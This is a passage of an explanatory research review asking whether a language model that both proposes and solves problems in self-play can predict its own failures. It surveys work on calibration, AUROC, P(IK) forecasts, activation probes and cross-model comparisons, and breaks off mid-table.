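# Whether a shared-weight proposer knows where its solver will fail

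## What would it mean for a proposer to know where its solver fails?

In self-play, a system learns from games or exercises that it sets for itself. The method became known through board games, where AlphaZero learned Go and chess by playing against versions of itself. With language models, one role, the proposer, usually writes problems, and another, the solver, attempts them. A program marks the attempts, and the marks provide the training signal for one or both roles. Self-play is attractive because, as *CompassPlay* (2026), a paper on how to reward proposers, explains, it can carry training beyond any fixed collection of human-written problems.

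In several of these systems, one network is both proposer and solver, so the same weights (the billions of learned numbers that make up the model) produce both the question and the wrong answer. Such a proposer may be able to find its solver's weak points in a way that a different model with the same information could not. But a proposer can also hit those weak points simply by being good at writing hard problems, so we need a testable definition. Here, a proposer "knows" where its solver fails if its problems hit that particular solver's weaknesses more often than its general skill at writing hard problems would explain. This definition makes no claim about awareness.

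### One round of the Absolute Zero Reasoner

The standard example is the Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR), which Zhao, Wu and colleagues described in *Absolute Zero* (2025). *CompassPlay* still used it as its baseline in September 2026. Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, and its coding variant. They supplied one trivial program, which returns its input, and no human-written problems.

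In a round, the model receives a prompt asking for a new Python function and one input to it, hard enough to serve as an "I.Q. test". The prompt also includes six programs from earlier rounds and an instruction to write something different. The model might write a function that removes the even numbers from a list, multiplies the rest together and sums the digits of the product, and provide a list as its input.

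Python then runs the program, which must finish without an error, return something, use no modules from a forbidden list, and give the same output on a second run. If it meets these requirements, its output becomes the answer key, so the proposer doesn't need to be able to solve its own problem.

Next the same network gets a different prompt, containing the program and the input, and has to predict the output. It makes eight separate attempts, and Python compares each with the key. The fraction correct is the pass rate. (AZR also uses this loop for tasks where the solver must find an input that yields a given output, or reconstruct a program from examples.) Finally the training algorithm makes one joint update to the weights, using the proposer's reward for the problems and the solver's reward for the answers. Both roles start the next round from the new weights.

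The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The proposer gets a learnability reward, meant to favour problems the solver can learn from. This reward is 0 if the solver's pass rate is 0 or 1, and otherwise 1 minus the pass rate.

| Correct attempts | Pass rate | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues describe this as a reward for moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward to a problem the solver gets right only once in eight tries. If the solver gets none of the eight right, the reward drops to zero, however instructive the failure.

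Eight attempts make a noisy sample, so the proposer does best with problems somewhat easier than those where its reward drops to zero. If the solver's true chance of solving a problem is p, the proposer's expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸. This peaks at about 0.65, when p is about 0.26. A proposer that could tell its solver's chances in advance would therefore write problems that the solver fails about three times in four. Such knowledge would raise the proposer's reward, which is one reason to expect training to draw on it if the network has any.

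### One set of weights or two

In a shared-weight system, the proposer and solver differ only in their prompts. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), the "challenger" is the model conditioned on a special prompt, and the solver is the same model conditioned on the challenger's question.

Similar systems differ in whether the proposer and solver share weights. In R-Zero, as *Questioning the Questions* (2026) summarises it, the question-writer and solver start as identical copies, but training them alternately makes them drift apart. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) also keeps separate weights for its solver and its "conjecturer". *CompassPlay* uses one shared model for its coding experiments and separate models for formal theorem proving.

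A proposer that starts as a separate copy of the solver becomes outdated as the solver learns. When the two share weights, every update to the solver also changes the proposer, even in runs that never reward the proposer. This complicates any comparison between trained and untrained proposers.

A proposer that shares its solver's weights might know where the solver will fail, because the causes of failure are in those weights. Suppose a model has stored the wrong date for a treaty, or tends to lose count inside nested loops. A proposer with different weights would have to discover these flaws by testing, whereas one with the same weights already contains them, and training might teach it to use that information. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) makes a related claim, that the transfer of knowledge between the two roles is a key advantage of sharing weights.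 The knowledge transferred there is skill, though, in that practice at writing valid optimisation problems helps the model solve them, and vice versa. A model could become much more skilled this way and still be unable to tell which problems it will get wrong.

But sharing weights does not mean sharing a computation. A network's computation also depends on its activations, the intermediate values it computes from the text in front of it, and a different prompt produces different activations. The solver's prompt has the network trace a program line by line, perhaps making a mistake at the fourth step, while the proposer's prompt has it write a program, which doesn't require running that trace. To target a weakness, the proposer would need something like the result of the trace before choosing what to write. AZR's prompt doesn't direct the proposer to consider how it would solve the program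 itself, since it calls the solver "a test subject" without indicating that the subject is the same model.

Some faults are also hard for the model itself to detect. If it has the wrong date for a treaty, it has that date as both proposer and solver, and it may be unable to tell the wrong date from a right one. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai et al., 2025) deals with a version of this problem. Its proposer and solver share weights, and for arithmetic and algebra no outside program supplies the answers. The paper sees no reason to trust the proposer's answer over the solver's, since both are "equally susceptible to error", so it uses the majority vote of many solver attempts as the answer key.

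A proposer could still learn about its solver by brute force. It could draft a problem, work through it several times in its own written reasoning, and keep the problem if its answers disagree. This would take about as much compute as running the solver, which anyone with a copy of the weights could do.

### Three ways to look well informed

A proposer might keep writing programs that divide negative numbers and use the remainder, while its solver keeps getting them wrong. Python's rule for the sign of the remainder differs from that of many other languages. There are at least three possible explanations for this pattern.

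One possibility is that the proposer knows only what is hard for models in general. For example, most models may make mistakes with negative remainders, and the proposer may have learned from its training text that people find them confusing. Models tend to find the same questions hard. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared three models of seven to nine billion weights and found that pairs of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, but knowing what is hard for models in general is still a decent guide to what is hard for any one of them. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) raises the same worry about self-description in general. A model's statement about itself may match its behaviour because the model knows how AI assistants generally behave.

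Feedback is another possible explanation. The proposer may have written a few such programs by accident, earned high rewards for them, and drifted towards writing more. A proposer that shared no weights with the solver could learn the same thing from the same results. In AZR, the proposer can learn this only through updates to its weights, because the six example programs in its prompt come without scores, and the store they come from keeps every valid task regardless of its reward. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) tested the trained model and its untrained base model on 800 of AZR's output-prediction problems from different stages of training, with eight attempts per problem for each model, and found that the problems got harder as training went on. Feedback would produce that trend, but so would a growing sense of what is hard for any solver,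 or inside knowledge that training has gradually put to use, so the trend alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The remaining possibility is privileged knowledge, which is information about a model's own behaviour that another model cannot match when it has the same inputs and the same record of that behaviour. To show such knowledge in the example, the proposer would have to favour negative remainders before seeing any results, and its own solver would have to be unusually bad at them. Ashuach and colleagues describe a model's internal state while it reads a question as a mixture of a public part, which any model could extract from the question, and a private part, which is the only part that counts as privileged. The private part includes, for example, whether the model's attempt to recall a fact has succeeded.

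*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) adds the condition that a system introspects only when it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any a third party could use with equal or less computation. In the paper's example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows that person the thermometer on waking. The person can now report a fever correctly, but only by reading an instrument that anyone in the room could read. By this standard, the brute-force proposer isn't introspecting when it works its own drafts over and over, because an outsider could do the same. A proposer that found the weak spot without repeated attempts would be doing something an outsider could not copy with so little computation.

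### A comparison that would isolate inside knowledge

The obvious experiment is to have a model write hard problems and count how often it fails them. On its own the count means little, since it mixes all three sources together. A better design uses two models, A and B, each in both roles, and tries all four pairings. Let F(P,S) be the failure rate of solver S on valid problems by proposer P. The own-solver advantage is then

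[F(A,A) − F(A,B)] − [F(B,A) − F(B,B)].

The left-hand bracket measures how much worse A does than B on A's problems. The right-hand bracket measures the same thing on B's problems. If A is just a weaker solver, it will do worse on both sets by about the same amount, and the subtraction will cancel that gap. The result measures how much each model's problems are especially hard for that model.

| | Solver A | Solver B |
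|---|---|---|
| Problems by A | 40% fail | 50% fail |
| Problems by B | 20% fail | 30% fail |

Here A fails 40% of its own problems and 20% of B's, while B fails 50% of A's problems and 30% of its own. Both models fail A's problems more often than B's by the same 20 points, so the advantage is (40 − 50) − (20 − 30) = 0. A writes harder problems for both models, and these results give no evidence that it targets its own weaknesses. If A had failed 55% of its own problems and the other three rates had stayed the same, the advantage would be 15 points.

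Differences of this kind between proposers are large in practice. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) had 19 leading models write 30 mathematics problems each and attempt one another's. About 39% of the valid problems were solved by every model other than the author, while the strongest author, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote problems that the others solved only 62.9% of the time on average. However, no model attempted its own problems, so the cells that matter most here, F(A,A) and F(B,B), are missing for every pair.

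Even with all four cells filled, several things can spoil the comparison, the simplest being invalid problems. If A's answer keys are wrong, solvers will be marked wrong on problems they got right. And if a proposer's own mistaken answer serves as the key, a solver with the same weights may make the same mistake and pass. This is why the comparison uses only valid problems with an independently checked key.

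Feedback is the factor most likely to be left uncontrolled. After a full AZR run, A has received many thousands of rewards based on A's results, and B has received none based on them. Any advantage A then shows could come entirely from this feedback. The experimenter must either withhold feedback, by having both models write their problems before any results exist, or equalise it, by giving both the same record of each solver's successes and failures. Research on self-knowledge usually equalises it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes the standard test, in which researchers train the target model and a second model on identical data about the target, then look for an advantage that only the target has.

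The measure also has limits that careful use cannot remove. It is symmetric, so swapping A and B in the formula leaves the value unchanged. If each model has a bonus against itself, the formula gives the sum of the two bonuses, and a single pair of models cannot show how much each contributes. A third model gives three pairs and three sums, which are enough to work out each bonus separately if proposer and solver effects simply add. That assumption is doubtful because percentages bunch up near 0 and 100. When the table above is recalculated in log-odds, a scale statisticians often use to compare rates, the advantage is slightly positive instead of zero. An effect small enough to depend on the choice of scale is therefore weak evidence.

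A positive value may also reflect habit, since A might tend to write counting problems and happen to be bad at solving them. To rule this out, the experimenter would ask A for problems both with and without a request for difficulty, and check that the advantage is larger with the request.

### Calibration, AUROC and probes

Much of the relevant evidence comes from a simpler task than writing problems, in which researchers give a model a question, ask how likely it is to answer correctly, and then check. A model that cannot predict whether it will answer a given question correctly is unlikely to invent questions that it will fail, except by making them harder in general or by using feedback. Success at prediction is weaker evidence that a model can write such questions, since recognising a question it will fail is easier than finding one among all possible problems.

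This work mostly uses two measures, calibration and AUROC, which are easy to confuse. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, a well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the probability that a predictor scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

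If a solver gets 60 of 100 problems right, a predictor that assigns every problem a 60% chance of success is perfectly calibrated on that set. But it is useless for finding failures. Every comparison between a success and a failure is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training models to state their confidence, warns about this case.

Now suppose a predictor assigns a 90% chance of success to 50 of the problems, of which the solver gets 45 right, and 30% to the other 50, of which it gets 15 right. This predictor is also perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is about 0.81, and its predictions show that failures are concentrated in the second group. If it assigned 45% and 15% instead, it would be poorly calibrated, but its AUROC would be the same. A proposer has to choose which problem to write, so it needs predictions that rank problems well, even if the percentages are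 not calibrated.

Researchers can predict whether a model will answer correctly by asking it, or by training a probe, a small classifier that makes the prediction from the model's activations. Ashuach and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on activations at the last token (the last word or word-piece) of each question, before the model had begun to answer. They then trained a similar probe to predict the first model's success from a different model's activations on the same questions. The gap in performance between the two probes estimates how much the first model's activations reveal about its own success beyond what another model's activations reveal.

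A high probe score shows that a classifier can extract the information from the model's activations, but not that the model uses it. These probes also read activations from a model that has already been given a complete question, whereas a proposer has to choose the question first, under a different prompt.

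## Can a language model tell in advance which tasks it will fail?

Language models can tell in advance which tasks they will fail, but only roughly. When researchers ask models to estimate their chance of success, the models overestimate it in almost every test, though most give somewhat higher estimates for the tasks they go on to solve. Classifiers that read a model's activations before it answers have often scored better, but on different tasks. Overconfidence alone need not hurt a proposer, because it only has to rank its possible problems.

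### P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, distinguished two judgements a model can make. P(True) is the probability that a particular answer is correct. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, judged from the question alone. They tested both on Anthropic models with up to 52 billion weights.

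P(True) needs no extra training. The model first answers a question, such as who was the third president of the United States. A new prompt then shows it the question and its answer and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability that the model gives to "(A)". With no worked examples in the prompt, these probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%. Twenty examples improved the calibration a good deal. On short-answer tasks, showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped.

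P(IK) needs training. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question in a large trivia set and marked them. A question the model got right 20 times became 20 examples labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They added a small extra output to the network and trained the whole network to predict the labels from the question.

A proposer needs something like P(IK), because it picks a problem before there is an attempt to which P(True) could be applied. It could attempt the problem and assess the result, but then it would be doing the solver's work. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) explains that psychologists make a similar distinction between a "feeling of knowing" before an answer and a judgement about an answer already produced.

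The table gives the AUROC of P(IK) for the 52-billion-weight model. The first column of results comes from training on trivia alone, and the second from training on the first four tasks together.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
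| School maths problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

After training on trivia, P(IK) ranked new trivia questions well and was well calibrated on them. On other tasks, how well it ranked questions varied, and its calibration was often poor. Its forecasts were mostly too low, and on the last-word task they were low for every question, whether or not the model could answer it. Training on all four tasks fixed the problem on the last-word task. On the school maths problems, which neither training set included, the wider training improved calibration but shifted the forecasts from mostly too low to too high. A proposer constantly faces new kinds of question because its job is to write problems unlike the earlier ones.

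P(IK) also depends on feedback from thousands of marked attempts. A good score shows that a network can learn from its results which questions it will miss, but doesn't show how much it could have predicted without them. Kadavath and colleagues add that the network may have learned how hard each question is in general, which only a comparison with another model could settle.

In the same paper, the model's forecast of its own success, P(IK), depended on what was in the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013, the model had a P(IK) of 18%, which rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. Hints towards the solution of a maths problem also raised P(IK), and incorrect hints partly misled the model. This dependence is sensible when the solver will see the same text, but a proposer often has the solution in its context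 because it has just written it. If its forecasts behave like P(IK), they will be too high for a solver that sees only the problem.

### Forecasts before programming tasks

Later studies mostly skip the special training and ask the model to estimate its chance of success as a percentage. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) did this in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, using 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. They showed the model each task, told it not to solve it, and warned that a later failure would be "a very costly mistake". They used a separate prompt to have the model write the program, and checked whether it worked. They turned off extended reasoning in models that had it, because a model could otherwise have solved the task in its hidden reasoning and reported the result as a forecast.

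All the models tested, from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, overestimated their success rates. Most were better than chance at ranking tasks by how likely they were to succeed. Among Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and seemed to rank tasks better, but most of them still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. The Llama and GPT families showed no trend with capability.

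In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether experience helps. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying a dollar for working code and charging a dollar for a failure. They kept the earlier contracts and their results in the prompt, and set the true chance of success at 50%. By the ninth contract, every model's average forecast was still above 50%. Several models, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, made much more money as they went along, but mainly by turning down more contracts. They got only slightly better at picking out the ones they would fail.

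The choice of tasks limits what this experiment can show about self-knowledge. The contracts came from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed (with small adjustments for two models released later). A model could get a perfect score by knowing what is hard for models in general. The experiment left out the other 676 tasks, which some models solved and others failed, and where knowledge of a particular solver would show up.

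On longer tasks, a model can gather information before estimating its chance of success. In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues had ten OpenAI and Anthropic models fix faults in real software projects, with up to 70 tool calls (commands that the model runs on a computer) per fault. The models gave a new estimate after each call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. The AUROC of the estimates was significantly higher after the work was finished than after the first call for only four of the ten models.

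*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) extended P(IK) to this kind of work and called the result P(IS), for "I succeed". The set-up is close to shared-weight self-play, because one run of a model attempted the task and a separate, differently prompted run of the same model forecast whether the first would succeed. Before the attempt, the forecaster could read the project's files but not change them or run any code. After the attempt, another run judged the proposed fix.

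| Model | Tasks solved | AUROC before the attempt | AUROC after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |

With 100 tasks, these figures are imprecise. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex before the attempt runs from 0.50 to 0.75, and for Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.49 to 0.78. Both intervals include 0.5, so the data do not rule out guessing for either model. Forecasts made before the attempt scored higher than those made after it for all three models, though none of the differences is individually significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was. On one task, adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the early forecast was 45% and included the main risk, getting the exact name of the setting wrong. The reviewer saw tidy code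 and gave it 82%, but the fix failed.

Before each attempt, Gemini 3 Pro forecast its chance of success, and these forecasts averaged 99%, which left almost no room to rank the tasks. If forecasts above 50% count as predicting success, the three models made the same prediction on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of these shared predictions were right. The models agreed largely because they were all too optimistic, and they could still rank the tasks differently.

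An AUROC of 0.62 would help a proposer pick problems that its solver will fail, but only a little. Suppose the proposer drafts 100 valid problems, of which the solver would fail 50, and keeps the 25 it rates least likely to be solved. About 16 of those would be problems the solver fails, compared with 12 or 13 if the proposer picked at random. This estimate assumes that the forecasts for successes and for failures follow bell curves of equal width, and that the proposer can produce valid problems to choose from.

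This calculation requires only a ranking of tasks. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) distinguishes ranking tasks from predicting how a particular attempt will go, such as noticing that this run has gone wrong when another run at the same task would succeed. Before the first step, all attempts at a task look the same, so a forecast made then can do little more than rank tasks. A proposer needs only this ranking, which a general sense of difficulty could supply. Whether another model could make the same forecasts equally well is a separate question, and *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) is sceptical that a model has an advantage in predicting its own failures.

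### Newer models and harder tasks

Models are still overconfident in the studies from the second half of 2026. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), a study of long agent tasks, the agents succeeded 31% of the time, but their average confidence was 77% halfway through and 65% at the end.

A more extreme case comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a frontier model estimated its chance of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its average forecast was 62%, but it solved only nine, or about 10%. Forecasting 50% for every conjecture would have given a lower squared error. The forecasts were still useful for ranking the conjectures. The model solved six of the 26 with forecasts of at least 70%, and three of the other 61. The AUROC was 0.71, although with nine successes a standard approximation gives a 95% interval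 from about 0.5 to 0.9. On a larger set of 92 conjectures, the AUROC was 0.66. The paper attributes the overconfidence to cases where the model reduced a conjecture to a problem that looked easier and counted the reduction as a full proof.

Models also adjust their confidence too little as questions get harder. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) measured confidence in chosen answers, which is closer to P(True) than to P(IK). One of its question sets, LifeEval, asks for an estimate in years and varies the difficulty by changing how close the estimate must be. When anything within 20 years counted, models were right 92% of the time and reported 80.5% confidence. Overconfidence grew as the margin narrowed. If the same is true of forecasts made before attempting a task, a proposer that looks for hard problems will be working where its confidence is least reliable.

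The same paper found that non-reasoning chat models gave multiples of 5% in 91% of their reports. Figures this coarse leave many tasks tied, so a proposer cannot use them to choose between those tasks. One remedy is to average repeated forecasts. *Blind Spots* (2026), a study of command-line tasks, averages five forecasts for each task.

It is unclear whether more capable models forecast better. In Kadavath and colleagues' experiments, the AUROC of P(IK) on new tasks generally rose with model size, but those models had been trained to make such forecasts. Barkan and colleagues tested models without that training and found that forecasts improved with capability only among Claude models. On the longer tasks, their reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes worse. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* reports that reasoning models' confidence in answers they had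 already given tracked correctness more closely than other models' did. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), however, cites work in which long reasoning improved performance but made self-assessment less accurate. These studies differ in when they measure confidence and how much reasoning they allow beforehand. Forecasts made with little or no reasoning are the closer match for a proposer that writes problems without first working through them.

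### Choices instead of reports

The percentage a model gives for its confidence may be a poor guide to what it can detect about itself, because the model may be reproducing how confident or modest people write in its training text. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoids this problem by borrowing from research on animals, which cannot report their confidence but can decline a test they are likely to fail.

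In Ackerman's Delegate Game, the model either answers each question or passes it to a teammate, aiming for as many right answers as possible between them. The prompt includes a record of earlier questions, from which the model can work out how good the teammate is. Ackerman had already tested each model on the same questions, so he could check whether it passed the ones it had got wrong to the teammate. He ran the game on 17 models, using science and factual questions, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version.

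A model could do well in this game by passing on questions that look hard. To account for that, Ackerman calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely two things are related after controlling for other factors. These factors included topic, question length and, for some question sets, how hard people had rated the questions. For some models, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

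The partial correlations between a model's earlier success and its decision to answer were modest. The highest was 0.3, which means that success accounted for about 9% of the variation left in that model's decisions. Many models had a significant correlation on some question sets, but few had one on all four. Newer models generally did better.

A model can be confident in a wrong answer, and it will then fail this test however well it detects its own confidence. Ackerman therefore ran a second analysis on the models whose answer probabilities were available. He measured a model's uncertainty by how evenly it spread probability over the options. This uncertainty predicted the model's choices better than correctness did, with a partial correlation of almost 0.5 for the best model. So some models act on something related to their own uncertainty. For a proposer, the weaker correlation with correctness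 matters more, because the proposer's reward depends on whether the solver fails rather than on whether it is unsure.

The models also relied on misleading cues. Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted passing on a question were associated with higher accuracy. For example, several models passed more often when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions. A proposer with the same habit would write questions with numeric answers when trying to write hard ones, and its solver would get them right.

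Ackerman's earlier interim report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, suggested a large difference between formats. Eight of 11 models raised their accuracy by passing on multiple-choice science questions, but only two did so on short-answer factual ones. When he swapped the formats, the advantage mostly stayed with multiple choice. That would be bad for proposers, because a model that hasn't yet written a problem has no options among which to recognise the answer. But accuracy also falls when a model passes too often or changes a right answer to a wrong one during the game. When he correlated each decision to answer or pass with the model's earlier result, the formats differed much less. In the later paper, which tested more models, the difference was not significant (P = 0.08). These results remove most of the reason to think that models need to see the options, though the formats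 may still differ.

In Ackerman's other, more demanding test, the Second Chance Game, the model sees a question it has answered before, is told that its answer was wrong but not what that answer was, and has to give a different one. To do this reliably, it must predict what it would have said. The best models changed their answers only about half as often as perfect self-prediction would require, after allowing for changes caused by the different wording of the prompt. Only three models, all from OpenAI, had results on both question sets that Ackerman could not attribute to some other strategy, such as adding randomness. A proposer would need this skill to write a problem that leads its solver to one specific wrong answer, but not to write problems the solver is merely likely to miss.

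### Activations before the first word of the answer

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict from a model's activations whether its answer to a question would be right. They recorded the activations after the model had read the question and just before it began its answer. The training labels came from the model's own graded attempts, 50 per question for the smaller models and five for the largest, GPT-OSS-20B.

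They compared the probe with two simpler predictors that have no access to the network. One uses only the number of words in the question. The other, TF-IDF, is based on which words appear in it, giving more weight to rare ones. The table shows AUROCs averaged over three sets of maths problems. For the first three models, success means that a single answer was right, but for GPT-OSS-20B it means the most common of five answers was right.

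| Model | Probe | Words used | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

In most rows, the activations predict failure clearly better than the wording does. A proposer that keeps 25 of its 100 drafts would keep about 22 that its solver fails if the AUROC is 0.84, compared with 16 if it is 0.62. But for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the number of words in the question was a better predictor than the linear probe. On programming tasks, the probes for two small Qwen coding models scored 0.91 and 0.90, while the words alone gave 0.86 and 0.84. Much of the information a probe picks up can therefore be in the wording of the question.

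Lugoloobi and colleagues found that probes on a model's activations predicted how hard problems were for humans better than they predicted the model's own success. They used about 4,000 problems from an American school competition, with difficulty scores based on students' results. They trained one probe to predict that score and another to predict the model's success rate. They measured both by rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order is exactly right and 0 when it is unrelated to the true order. The probes reached 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty. For the model's own success, they reached 0.64 with the two Qwen maths models, and with GPT-OSS-20B they fell from 0.58 to 0.40 as its reasoning increased.

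So the activations predict what people find hard more accurately than what the model will get wrong. But these are different things. On the same problems, the success probe predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the students' results did, at every level of reasoning. As reasoning increased, the correlation between the probe's predictions and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. This makes sense if longer reasoning lets the model solve problems that students find hard but leaves it with other weaknesses.

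Lugoloobi and colleagues call this a model-specific notion of difficulty. Their comparison supports part of that description by showing that the signal differs from what is hard for school students. But another language model might fail the same problems for the same reasons, and its activations might predict those failures just as well. Ackerman's controls have a similar gap, since they cover how hard a question is for people but not for other models.

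Failures become harder to predict as a model reasons more, which matters for newer systems because they routinely reason at length. On the maths sets, GPT-OSS-20B's success rate rose from 87% at low reasoning to 92% at high, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. One plausible cause is that the outcome of a long calculation depends on steps the model has not yet taken when the probe reads its activations. The information may also still be present in a form that a linear probe misses, since a small neural network trained on the same activations scored 0.76 at high reasoning. But the network did much worse than the linear probe at predicting the success rate on the competition problems. Five attempts per question also make the labels noisy, and a model that is right 92% of the time supplies few failures to learn from, so it is unclear how much of the information is lost.

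### Signals that arrive during the answer

Predictions improve a good deal once the model has started to answer. Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, trained a small add-on network called Gnosis on marked answers to predict whether a new answer is correct. Gnosis has about five million weights and leaves the model unchanged. It takes as input the model's activations over the whole question and answer, along with the attention patterns, which record how strongly each position in the text draws on the others.

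On competition maths, Gnosis had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.96 for three Qwen3 models and 0.85 for GPT-OSS-20B. It scored 0.83 to 0.89 on trivia and 0.74 to 0.82 on a broad test of academic knowledge. For the smallest Qwen3 model, Gnosis scored 0.95 on maths, while a simpler probe that reads only the final token of the answer scored 0.86, which suggests that evidence of an error is spread along the whole answer.

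Gnosis comes close to its best accuracy after reading 40% of an answer. That is early enough to stop a failing attempt and save the remaining computation, but too late for a proposer, which has to choose a problem before the solver has written anything. To get such a signal, the proposer would have to start solving each draft problem, which is the brute-force method with perhaps half the computation. The signal is also not very specific to the model that wrote the answer. A Gnosis module trained on the smallest model judged a larger sibling's maths answers with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.96 for a module trained on the sibling itself.

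### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

A good probe score doesn't show that the model itself has a forecast it can use. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes in a router, a program that sends each question to a model that is likely to answer it correctly at a low price. On one set of maths questions, the router matched the best model's accuracy at about 70% lower cost. Only the router acted on the predictions, and the models answered the questions they received as they would have without the probes.

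A network can contain this information without using it. Its activations carry many features of a question, such as the topic, the size of the numbers and how familiar a name is, because the network needs them to write an answer. The probe learns from thousands of marked attempts which combination of these features predicts failure. The network's later layers have not been trained to do this, and they may never compute that combination when the model states a percentage or writes a problem.

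The length of a model's reasoning may not depend on the forecast of failure that a probe can read. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B wrote more on problems that students find hard, even those it could reliably solve, and they conclude that length reflects human difficulty rather than the model's own chance of failure. The evidence is mixed, because the model also wrote more on problems where its success rate was low. Still, if the forecast determined length, the model would probably not write at length on problems it nearly always solves.

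Reading a signal from a model's activations is not enough to show that the model uses it. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) trains probes to see whether the activations identify the step where an agent's work went wrong, then uses a method called grafting to see whether exposing that information improves the model's own answers. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* takes a more practical approach, using an outside program to read the model's judgements before and after each attempt and decide whether the model should try again. The equivalent test for a proposer would be to change its activations, as it writes problems, along the direction the probe reads, and see whether its solver's pass rate on those problems changes.

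A proposer also starts without a complete question. Once it has written most of one, its activations may well contain something like the signal these probes read, and it could use that signal to add a step or start again. But a probe trained under the solver's prompt may not work under the proposer's, and a proposer that writes its problem in one go has little chance to revise.

Training could teach a model to predict which tasks it will fail. Kadavath and colleagues did this with P(IK), training a network on marked answers to turn whatever information it held into a usable forecast. The reward in a system like the Absolute Zero Reasoner gives a proposer an incentive to learn the same thing, though much less directly. P(IK) training labels each question and trains only the forecast. The proposer gets one score per problem, based on eight attempts, and has to learn from it both how to write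 valid problems and which ones its solver will fail.

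## Does a model predict its own errors better than another model can?

A model usually predicts its own errors only about as well as another model does when both have the same record of the first model's successes and failures. The main exception so far is factual questions on which models differ, where a model's own activations predict its success slightly better than another model's activations do. The same comparison shows no advantage in mathematics, which many self-play systems are trained on.

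### Two large models trained on the same records

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, two models of similar size, to separate a model's self-knowledge from a general sense of which questions are hard. Both models answered questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, and a judge model with the answer key marked their responses.

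Xiao and colleagues then trained each model to predict Qwen's marks and, separately, Llama's marks. That gave four predictors, each trained on about 10,000 questions and tested on about 3,500 new ones. One version of the prompt contained the question and asked whether the named model would answer it correctly. A second version also included that model's response. The forecast was the probability the predictor gave to "yes".

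| Predictor | Predicts the success of | Accuracy, question only | AUROC, question only | AUROC, with the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 83.1% | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen | 82.8% | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen | Llama | 78.2% | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama | Llama | 77.6% | 0.747 | 0.788 |

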